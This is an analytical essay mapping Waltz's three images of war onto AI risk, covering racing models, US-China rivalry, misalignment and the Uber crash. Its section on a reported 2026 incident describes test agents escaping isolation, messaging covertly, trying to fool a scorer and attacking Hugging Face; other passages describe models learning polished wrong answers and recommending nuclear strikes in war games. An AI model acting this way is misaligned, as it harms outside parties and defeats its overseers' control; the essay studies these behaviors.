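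In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give historical reasons not to confuse structural risk with international anarchy. They point out that races to cut corners on safety were common in industries such as steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies took part because other people bore the cost of accidents, and the races ended when regulation made the companies bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't analyze military AI, so they don't claim that regulation would also end races between armies.

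The historian Niall Ferguson is much less confident that governments can control the companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he compares the leading American AI companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*. He thinks a federal regulator would have as little power over them as the FBI had over organized crime in the 1950s and 1960s. If he is right, the government's authority over the companies is only nominal, and their situation might count as anarchy in Waltz's sense after all.

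Some of Ferguson's evidence suggests that the government is weak. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million, which is less than a senior researcher can earn at a top laboratory. But most of his evidence suggests that the government could act and has chosen not to. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to stop the states from regulating its development. In June President Trump signed an order asking some developers to voluntarily submit powerful models for review before release. The comparison with the Mafia also weakens Ferguson's argument, since federal prosecutors broke up its governing commission in the 1980s. And AI companies, unlike Mafia families, can sue one another and call the police if someone attacks their buildings.

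Rivalry with China is one reason for this restraint. When Trump postponed an earlier version of the order in May, he told reporters it might get in the way of America's lead over China. A government with no authority above it that fears falling behind another such government may decide that regulating its own companies is too risky. In that case, the third image partly explains why a domestic race stays unregulated. Ferguson also thinks the two races are connected in this way, and expects that less rivalry between the superpowers would let the companies behave better.

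The second image offers a different explanation based on domestic politics. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by a co-founder of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than 125 million dollars in a year to oppose regulation. It argues that rules would help China win. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are worried about China, listening to an industry that finds China a useful argument, or both.

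### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

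Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses may think this even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

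#### How safe can the leader afford to be?

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, but the runner-up limits how safe it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. The runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up will therefore not try to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently, s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

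With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If there is no enmity, every team takes full precautions.

The model contains no government, so anarchy is constant across these cases, yet the risk ranges from 0 to 70 percent. This agrees with Schweller's point that anarchy is fairly harmless if nobody has anything to fear from anybody else. A government could still reduce the risk, for instance by forbidding any team to launch a system with a safety level below 0.9.

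#### One careful leader

Armstrong and colleagues did not work out what happens if one agent changes its behavior, but the answer follows from their model's rules. Suppose the leader in the first example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, insists on complete safety no matter what. If it has only one rival, the rival can now win with a safety level just below 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to about 30 percent.

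But suppose a third team is just 0.1 behind the second. Those two now race each other, the winner's safety drops to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. The leader's good behavior changes the risk a lot in both cases, but it lowers the risk only if the teams behind it are not in a close race. The leader also loses a race it would have won.

#### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually increase the danger. They were more surprised to find that information does too. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when enmity is 1 and µ is 2.

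| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When the teams have no information, extra teams increase the risk because each team is less likely to win. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, so a team with one chance in five has less reason to be careful than a team with one chance in two. Information can increase the risk because a team that knows a rival is close behind knows it can't take many precautions without being overtaken.

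However, adding teams can sometimes make disaster less likely. If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams but only about 1.3 percent for five. When enmity and µ are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if they know everyone's capability and 78 percent if they know only their own. It is lowest, at 50 percent, if they know no one's capability, including their own.

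The finding about information seems to conflict with the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which identifies a danger in secrecy. Outsiders can't easily check what a military AI system can do, and some governments exaggerate their systems while others hide them. In a crisis, leaders may assume the worst about an enemy's AI and escalate over a capability the enemy doesn't have.

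The two claims are compatible because the teams in the model judge the odds correctly, even when they don't know who is ahead. If a real government has a lead of 0.3 but wrongly believes it has none, it will take no precautions, and accurate information would make it more careful. Whether information helps therefore depends partly on what people believed before they got it. The model also considers only information about capability. A team that could verify its rivals' precautions might have less reason to skimp on its own.

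The model also assumes that there is one winner and one moment of victory, and that safety always slows a team down, although an AI system that nobody can control may be a poor product. It is best used to work out which conditions make a race more dangerous, and its percentages are not forecasts.

### Is anyone actually racing?

Ferguson sees two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and one between the United States and China. He has good evidence that the American government thinks it is in a race, since the White House has said its national strategy is to achieve global dominance in AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an "AI acceleration strategy" for the armed forces. Anthropic said in May that it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's, and urged policymakers to lock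 in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The evidence that companies are racing is also fairly strong. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave more than 50 large organizations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was not among them and immediately proposed a different approach. Ferguson interprets Anthropic's project as a show of strength directed at its rivals, but the company described it as a precaution.

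Ferguson's evidence about China is thinner. He quotes Chen Yixin, the head of state security, who called for research to prevent risks from frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. That sounds more like fear than an attempt to race ahead. The rest is Ferguson's inference about what China's leader, Xi Jinping, might reasonably think. Xi might suspect that the United States will strike before China completes its military buildup, and might move first by taking control of trade with Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's best chips. Ferguson attributes this danger partly to the "paranoid psychology of any Marxist-Leninist leader" and partly to a rational fear of waiting, so his explanation draws on more than one of Waltz's images.

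Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, doubts that the United States and China are in the race that many Americans describe. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence of an all-out Chinese effort to reach superintelligence first, and that talk of a race could help cause one.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for doubt. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organizations need time to adapt to it. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the "normal technology" view and contrasts it with the view that AI may become an autonomous power beyond human control. If AI is a normal technology, nobody wins everything by being first, and a company or country can survive being a few months behind. In the racing model, enmity would then be low and the leader could be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less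 about a race to invent AI methods than about a race to use them without enough oversight.

That second kind of race may already be under way in war. According to the Federation of American Scientists, fighting in Ukraine has driven armies to deploy AI-enabled systems quickly, and testing has often not kept up. Drones that can work without GPS or radio are useful there even if superintelligence is never built.

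The disagreement is therefore partly about what the race is for. There is good evidence of competition over chips, customers and military uses, but much less evidence that both governments are racing toward a single finish line. A security dilemma can arise without one, however. If Washington believes that Beijing is racing, it will speed up, which will give a Chinese government that was not racing more reason to start. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest on this point, because it implies that officials could still avoid some of the danger by checking what the other side is doing.

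The racing model also gives a reason for caution about Anthropic's advice. A longer lead makes the leader safer only if enmity rises proportionally less. A lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5. If the leader doubles its lead to 0.4 by denying chips to its rival, but this also doubles enmity to 0.8, its safety level is still 0.5. The rival in the model also cannot attack, whereas China could respond to a growing gap by moving against Taiwan, as Ferguson fears. He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The Americans did not use their monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, but he doubts that Xi would trust them to show the same restraint today.

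### Harm without a rival

Many of the harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural would remain even if everyone stopped racing. They mention that AI could favor large companies so much that a few dominate their markets. It could also make it cheaper to replace workers with machines, and easier to collect and sell personal information. Competition may speed some of this up, but a monopoly could still replace its workers. These are problems for existing governments, and a world government would not obviously handle them better.

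International anarchy explains only part of some structural risks. Clarke and Whittlestone use fossil fuels to illustrate how a technology can do harm even though it works as intended and nobody misuses it. People burned coal because it was useful, not because of anarchy. But anarchy is a large part of the reason each country hopes the others will make the expensive cuts in emissions.

People could also gradually lose influence over their own institutions. Kilian describes how companies and governments, for the sake of efficiency, give AI systems more and more of the decisions that people used to make. The systems' output then becomes part of the information used in their later decisions, and the range of choices narrows. Kilian supports this by saying that AI systems are inherently deterministic. That is misleading, since chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, but his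 argument doesn't need the claim. A system can be somewhat random and still steer most people toward the same few options.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, takes this worry further by arguing that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies and relies on machines for its defense has less reason to care what its citizens want. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. It also passes the one-agent test easily, since a single official or company that refused to use AI would make little difference.

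Whether this belongs with anarchy depends on why people give up control. In some scenarios that Clarke and Whittlestone mention, competent people hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. When the competitors are states, Waltz's third image fits these scenarios well, and a trusted authority above the states might let them all slow down together. But people may also give up control because it is convenient. A world government would have no rivals, but its officials could still leave one decision after another to machines that were cheaper than people and usually right.

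## Where does harm that begins in the AI system itself belong?

When an official leaves a decision to an AI system, it sometimes won't serve the purpose he intended. In Waltz's scheme, technologies such as weapons and railways change what people can do and have reason to fear, but only people have aims. An AI system that pursues goals nobody gave it is not a person, a state or a system of states, so it has no obvious place in the three images.

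### How a system can learn the wrong goal

Researchers call this problem misalignment. Suppose a company trains a system to answer medical questions by having people rate its answers, and the training makes the kinds they approve of more common. The company wants true answers, but raters can only reward answers that look true to them. If, on hard questions, they approve an honest "I don't know" 30 percent of the time and a polished wrong answer 80 percent of the time, training will push the system toward polished wrong answers, although nobody asked for them and the code has no bug.

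*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a similar example, in which a system gives confident answers that hold up under human scrutiny although it "knows" they are wrong. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to include even an instinct-like bias left over from training. It seems best to read "want" and "believe" just as loosely when applied to AI agents, as descriptions of what they write and do.

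The document contrasts misalignment with mistakes, as when a system running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Ordinary testing works well against mistakes, whether people or machines make them. For misalignment, the document recommends limiting the system's access and watching what it does, as companies do with an employee they can't trust.

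### Room for a fourth cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme would class both the polished wrong answers and the burned-out line as accidents, because nobody intended either. Later schemes separated the two. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) named four sources of risk and described the cause of each: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal).

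The first three closely match the proposed counterparts of Waltz's images, and Hendrycks and colleagues link accidents to organizations. The internal cause matches none of the counterparts. It covers systems that pursue a flawed objective to extremes, drift toward new goals, seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, or deceive the people overseeing them.

Google DeepMind's document sorts risks partly by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary, and structural risks come from factors such as incentives and culture. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, keep only misuse, misalignment and systemic risk as main categories. They treat accidents, corporate indifference and races as "risk amplifiers" that make all three worse, so races play a role much like Waltz's permissive causes.

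All three schemes give misalignment its own heading. But a heading can be just a convenient way to group remedies, which is how Google DeepMind's document describes its four areas. The headings therefore don't settle whether misalignment belongs in one of Waltz's images. A recent incident makes that question easier to answer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of its models that work through long tasks on their own. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

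OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared storage system. By July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving it, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the strings, and they set out to fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers.

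The agents were apparently wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks with the strings they already had.

The numbers are probably more reliable than the account of motives. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company had agreed on the questions with them in advance and could remove confidential details from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

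### As an accident of the developer

Much of the story supports a second-image explanation. In late June, agents had already gained administrator access to the storage system and used it to leave messages. On July 4, their heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, worked on the vulnerability, switched to a fresh copy of the system and approved new experiments on July 7. By the next day, agents were leaving messages again. A high-reliability theorist would say that OpenAI had a clear warning and should have kept the agents from sharing a storage system at all.

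This explains how the attack became possible, but not what the agents did with the opportunity. Faced with an empty storage system, they built a new message board, whereas a stuck valve doesn't look for another way to cause a meltdown. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also realized that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical.

The attack still counts as an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since nobody at OpenAI intended it. Unintended harm from a system that deceived its developer for years would count too, so calling the attack an accident doesn't settle whether the cause was carelessness, the system's goals or both.

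### With the machine in place of man

One could extend the first image to machines by claiming that the main cause of harm is what AI systems are disposed to do. The agents' decision to join an attack they recognized as wrong supports this claim. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part.

But few of the agents behaved like the selfish people in Waltz's chapters. They joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers", and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent tried to delay a risky experiment it had promised to run. Another told it the results would save hundreds of agents, and it seems to have given in. Niebuhr wrote in 1932 that patriotism turns the unselfishness of individuals into the selfishness of nations, and the agents' loyalty to one another did similar harm to outsiders.

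This placement is problematic because a company trained these agents, whereas nobody designed human nature. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed the board's requests. If so, decisions at OpenAI produced part of their "nature", and the explanation leads back to the second image. Wijk and colleagues could not settle this because their inquiry did not cover the agents' training.

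A model's dispositions, unlike human nature, can differ from one version to the next, so Waltz's objection about 1910 and 1914 is weaker here. If one model attacks and another doesn't in the same test, the difference between them may well be the cause. In the Hugging Face case, about 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. But without knowing how many copies of each OpenAI launched, nobody can tell which model was more inclined to attack.

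Human faults also still matter if the AI system takes the place of man in Waltz's first image. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many methods of aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A system that reliably does what people want can do so for a terrorist as well as for a doctor. They think some methods could avoid this tradeoff in principle. But if the methods in use don't, correcting the system's faults will make those of its users more dangerous.

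### As a fourth image

Perhaps AI systems are a new kind of actor and need a fourth image, which would be the "internal" cause that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Anyone who accepts this image would have to think that AI systems would do serious harm even if users were honest, developers were careful and nobody was racing. Some people come close to this view. Tegmark, for example, replied to Amodei that nobody knows how to control very powerful systems, which would be just as true if there were only one patient developer. Hendrycks and colleagues don't go so far, since they list the internal cause alongside three others.

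The attack gives this view some support. OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and it had not built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behavior, so the agents acted against its instructions and apparently its wishes. But OpenAI had just seen agents misuse the same kind of storage system, so it is a poor example of a careful developer. A similar incident at a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would be much better evidence.

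The medical example suggests how that might happen. A better-run company could hire more expert raters, who would catch more of the polished wrong answers. But if the system became better than any expert, the company could not hire anyone able to catch them. In its document, Google DeepMind expects supervision to become harder as systems get further ahead of their overseers, and proposes using other AI systems to help. If that help proves unreliable, good management will make less of a difference and a fourth image will become more plausible.

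### As anarchy among AI agents

Google DeepMind's definition of structural risk allows for harm from interactions between several AI systems, so Waltz's third image might apply among the agents themselves. No agent on the message board could enforce an agreement or protect another. The agents made rules in response, including calls to "hold" or "veto" an action and a system of owners for shared work. Some followed the rules strictly. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically.

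But Waltz used anarchy to explain why actors who might prefer peace end up harming one another. These agents mostly helped one another and harmed an outsider. Some gave up their own chance of success for the group, whereas Rousseau's hunter took the hare because he couldn't rely on his companions. Wendt's idea of anarchy among friends describes the agents better than Waltz's idea of anarchy does.

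The agents may have trusted each other easily because most were copies of one model, and some had the same task. A hunter who knew that the other four were copies of himself could expect them to stay at their posts if he stayed. Agents that worked for rival companies and had conflicting goals might behave more like Waltz's states.

Humans also still had authority over them. Early on July 12, many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI could have stopped all of them at any time, although that power is of little use until someone notices the need for it.

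The situation also mattered in other ways. According to the report, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which means at least 20,000, so no more than about 6 percent of them used the board. Almost all the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, which suggests that contact with the others made a large difference. But agents usually found the board while looking for ways to cheat on an impossible task, so they may already have differed from the rest. Separating the effects of disposition and situation requires experiments that change one and hold the other constant.

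### Language models in charge of states

Researchers have run such experiments by letting language models play or advise governments in invented crises. In an early one, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of imaginary nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results of that experiment. Most models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Newer studies provide more explanation of why models escalate.

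#### The same models in different situations

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a model play a stripped-down security dilemma. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. A player did best by attacking an opponent who did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the opponent attacked. Mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Each of four models played each version of the game 20 times, for 320 games in all.

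| Version of the game | Share of games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

The models differed widely in how often they attacked, but these effects also appeared within individual models, which is good evidence that the situation had an effect.

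Simple arithmetic explains much of the increase in war with three players, even though the increase seems to support Waltz's view that a world with more great powers is more dangerous. If each player has the same independent chance of starting a war, a rate of 65 percent with two players implies about 79 percent with three. Extra fear may also account for some of the increase, since Chupilkin found that the models wrote more about vulnerability and striking first when there were three of them.

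The game also gave every player a reason to attack even a peaceful neighbor, or in Schweller's terms, to be a robber. Rousseau's hunters had no such reason. So the game can't show that fear alone is enough to cause war.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used much richer crises. Three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, secretly and simultaneously choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a score that the models did not see, with all-out nuclear war at 1,000. GPT-5.2's highest score per game had a median of 175 in games without a deadline, roughly the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with one, above the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 850 in both kinds of game.

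The deadline seems to have greatly changed one model's behavior and barely affected another's. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. None of the models chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the enemy, even when losing.

#### Different models in the same situation

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed the enemy's ability to hit back. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest with a country that had none. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory. The table gives the launch rate for four of the models, with 30 runs for each figure.

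| Model | Sides level, English | Sides level, Japanese | Already winning, English | Already winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Fear of attack can't explain these launches, because the other country could not retaliate. When their country was already winning, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run and Opus in none, although they had the same instructions. That is strong evidence that the two models have different dispositions. But even Opus recommended a launch in 90 percent of the English runs in a third scenario, where its side was losing and had no other way to win.

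The effect of language is harder to classify, because translating the instructions changes nothing about the two countries. In a further test, Touchent kept the instructions in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. When its side was already winning, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. Some launches may therefore have had more to do with winning a game than with a willingness to kill people.

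Jensen and colleagues, who work at a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, collected by far the most answers. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and recommended using them in less than 2 percent.

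In scenarios identical except for the country's name, the rate averaged over the models was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This somewhat resembles second-image reasoning, since the models gave different advice to different states in the same position. Some of the difference may be sensible, because governments have different nuclear doctrines.

The dispositions were also narrow and unstable. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. A tendency that appears only in some runs is a weak counterpart to human nature, though it could still be dangerous in a system that many people consult.

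All these results have limits. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to the human ones at first but diverged in later rounds, and their explanations stressed stability and cooperation. So not every study finds escalation. Developers also replace models quickly, and a newer version may respond differently.

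This evidence suggests that a model's disposition is largely how it responds to a situation. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 looked passive or ruthless depending on the kind of game, so a test under one condition would have missed one of these behaviors. None of these studies tests anarchy itself, because none compares players who have an authority above them with players who don't. Chupilkin's game could be adapted to make this comparison by adding a referee who punishes attackers in half of the games.

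## Are these kinds of risk, or causes of the same event?

A language model's choice in a war game can depend on both its disposition and its situation, so attributing the choice to only one of them leaves out part of the explanation. Comparing Waltz's images with kinds of AI risk raises the same problem. Waltz concluded that several causes combine to produce each war, whereas people often use misuse, accident and structural risk to sort harmful events into separate groups.

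### How Waltz's causes combine

Waltz illustrated his view that "no single image is ever adequate" by pointing out that people who favored one image still used the others when making decisions. Bismarck usually thought about the balance among states, but he hesitated over an alliance with Russia partly because he feared its internal instability. John Stuart Mill was more interested in how peoples governed themselves. In 1859 he told an Italian correspondent that England sympathized with Italy's struggle for freedom but could not act, because Austria was the only ally it could count on against France and Russia.

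Waltz ended his book with the *Federalist Papers*, the essays of 1787 and 1788 that argued for the new American constitution. John Jay warned that if the thirteen states formed several confederations instead of one, the confederations would always be fighting or afraid of having to fight. Alexander Hamilton added that people are "ambitious, vindictive, and rapacious". A king's vanity, an assembly's folly or a clash of commercial interests could start a war. None of these is inevitable, but Hamilton thought there were too many of them for independent neighbors to expect lasting harmony.

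Any one of Hamilton's causes can start a war without the others, but each depends on the separation that Jay described. Suppose that vanity, folly and commerce have independent chances of 10, 20 and 30 percent of leading two neighbors to war in a given decade. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. Eliminating the kings' vanity would lower it only to 44 percent. A union that reliably settled every quarrel would prevent all of these wars, but no real union is that reliable, and the American one broke down into civil war in 1861.

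On this account, every war has a cause from the first or second image and another from the third, so nobody could sort wars into first-image and third-image wars. Waltz thought we need the first two images to know what forces determine policy, and the third to judge how much those forces matter.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe blamed the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly on competition. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates such crashes without assigning blame, later published a much more detailed account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It reconstructs what happened on the night of March 18, 2018, as the car drove at about 45 miles an hour toward a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

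| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | A laser sensor detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving |
| 4.2 | The software classifies her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
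| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle again and fully in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and the software begins a one-second pause in which it holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel |

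Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers also had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers said they routinely encountered them.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, and by then braking could no longer prevent one.

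The car also had Volvo's automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk, assuming its sensors worked ideally. The brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced the disabled emergency brake to this competition, but Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car had no way to decide which system's braking commands to follow. Both accounts could be true. Uber solved these problems in the nine months after the crash, and a company in less of a hurry might have solved them before testing on public roads. Still, the NTSB's account makes the competitive explanation less certain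 than it was when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their article.

### Who or what caused the crash?

A human driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and didn't look up until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her less hard.

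Uber had made it easier for her to get away with this. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which it said let it run more cars. Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, fired nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

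The table sorts the causes by where they lie. The first four rows come from the NTSB's formal statement of causes, which doesn't mention competition.

| Where the cause lies | What went wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | She watched her phone instead of the road | Probable cause, according to the NTSB |
| Company | It assessed risks poorly, supervised drivers poorly and did too little about their inattention | Contributing cause, which the NTSB traced to a poor safety culture |
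| Pedestrian | She crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | Contributing cause, according to the NTSB |
| Regulator | Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee testing | Contributing cause, according to the NTSB |
| Market | Engineers felt pressure to keep up with competitors | Cause proposed by Zwetsloot and Dafoe |

The list could be longer. The median had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

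If the crash had to go in one group, it would probably be accident, because nobody intended it. That label is a little awkward, since the software held back the brakes as designed. If the categories are treated as causes, the driver's inattention fits Waltz's first image, the company's safety culture fits the proposed counterpart of his second, and competitive pressure is structural. Arizona's weak oversight fits the third image poorly, since Uber was not in anarchy.

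These causes also explain different things. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, put two people in each test car. Cruise was competing in the same market, so competition alone can't explain why Uber's driver had no colleague beside her. A difference between the companies explains it better, though part of that difference may have been that Uber's self-driving unit was in more danger of losing its funding. Competition might better explain why so many companies were testing unfinished software on public roads.

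### Why the shares add up to 300 percent

After listing several causes, people may want to know how much each one contributed. Suppose a test car kills a pedestrian if and only if three independent conditions hold: the driver isn't watching (probability 0.5), the software misjudges the pedestrian (0.2), and no backup brake is working (0.1). The probability of a death in each encounter with a pedestrian is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, so a thousand encounters lead to ten deaths on average.

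Any one of three changes would prevent all ten deaths. Drivers could always watch the road, the software could never misjudge anyone, or the backup brake could always work. Each of the three failures therefore accounts for 100 percent of the deaths, and their "shares" add up to 300 percent.

The lives saved by partial improvements can't simply be added together either. Halving any one of the probabilities saves five lives, but halving all three saves 8.75, not 15. The credit each measure gets also depends on the order in which the company takes them. If it trains its drivers, then improves its software and then installs better brakes, and each measure halves one probability, the training saves five lives, the software 2.5 and the brakes 1.25. In the opposite order, the brakes would save five and the training 1.25.

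One way to make the total equal 100 percent is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint gains. It averages each condition's contribution over every possible order of removing the conditions. In this example, each condition gets a third. But each would also get a third if the probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, because removing any one condition would still prevent every death. A company deciding where to spend its money needs to know how much each probability would fall for a given cost, which the Shapley value doesn't measure.

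Alternative causes create the reverse problem. If either of two conditions is enough to cause a death and both are present, removing only one saves nobody, so their shares add up to zero. Waltz had this kind of case in mind when he warned that removing one of several causes may not end their effect.

Competition can affect several conditions at once. If it raises each of the three probabilities by half, they become 0.75, 0.3 and 0.15, and the probability of a death rises from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent. Competition would then be responsible for most of the deaths even though it isn't one of the three conditions, and an investigator who looked only at the car and its driver could easily miss it. Something like this may have happened at Uber, where pressure to make progress could have encouraged both the smaller crews and the testing without Volvo's brakes. This is a guess, and Uber's own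 explanations don't confirm it.

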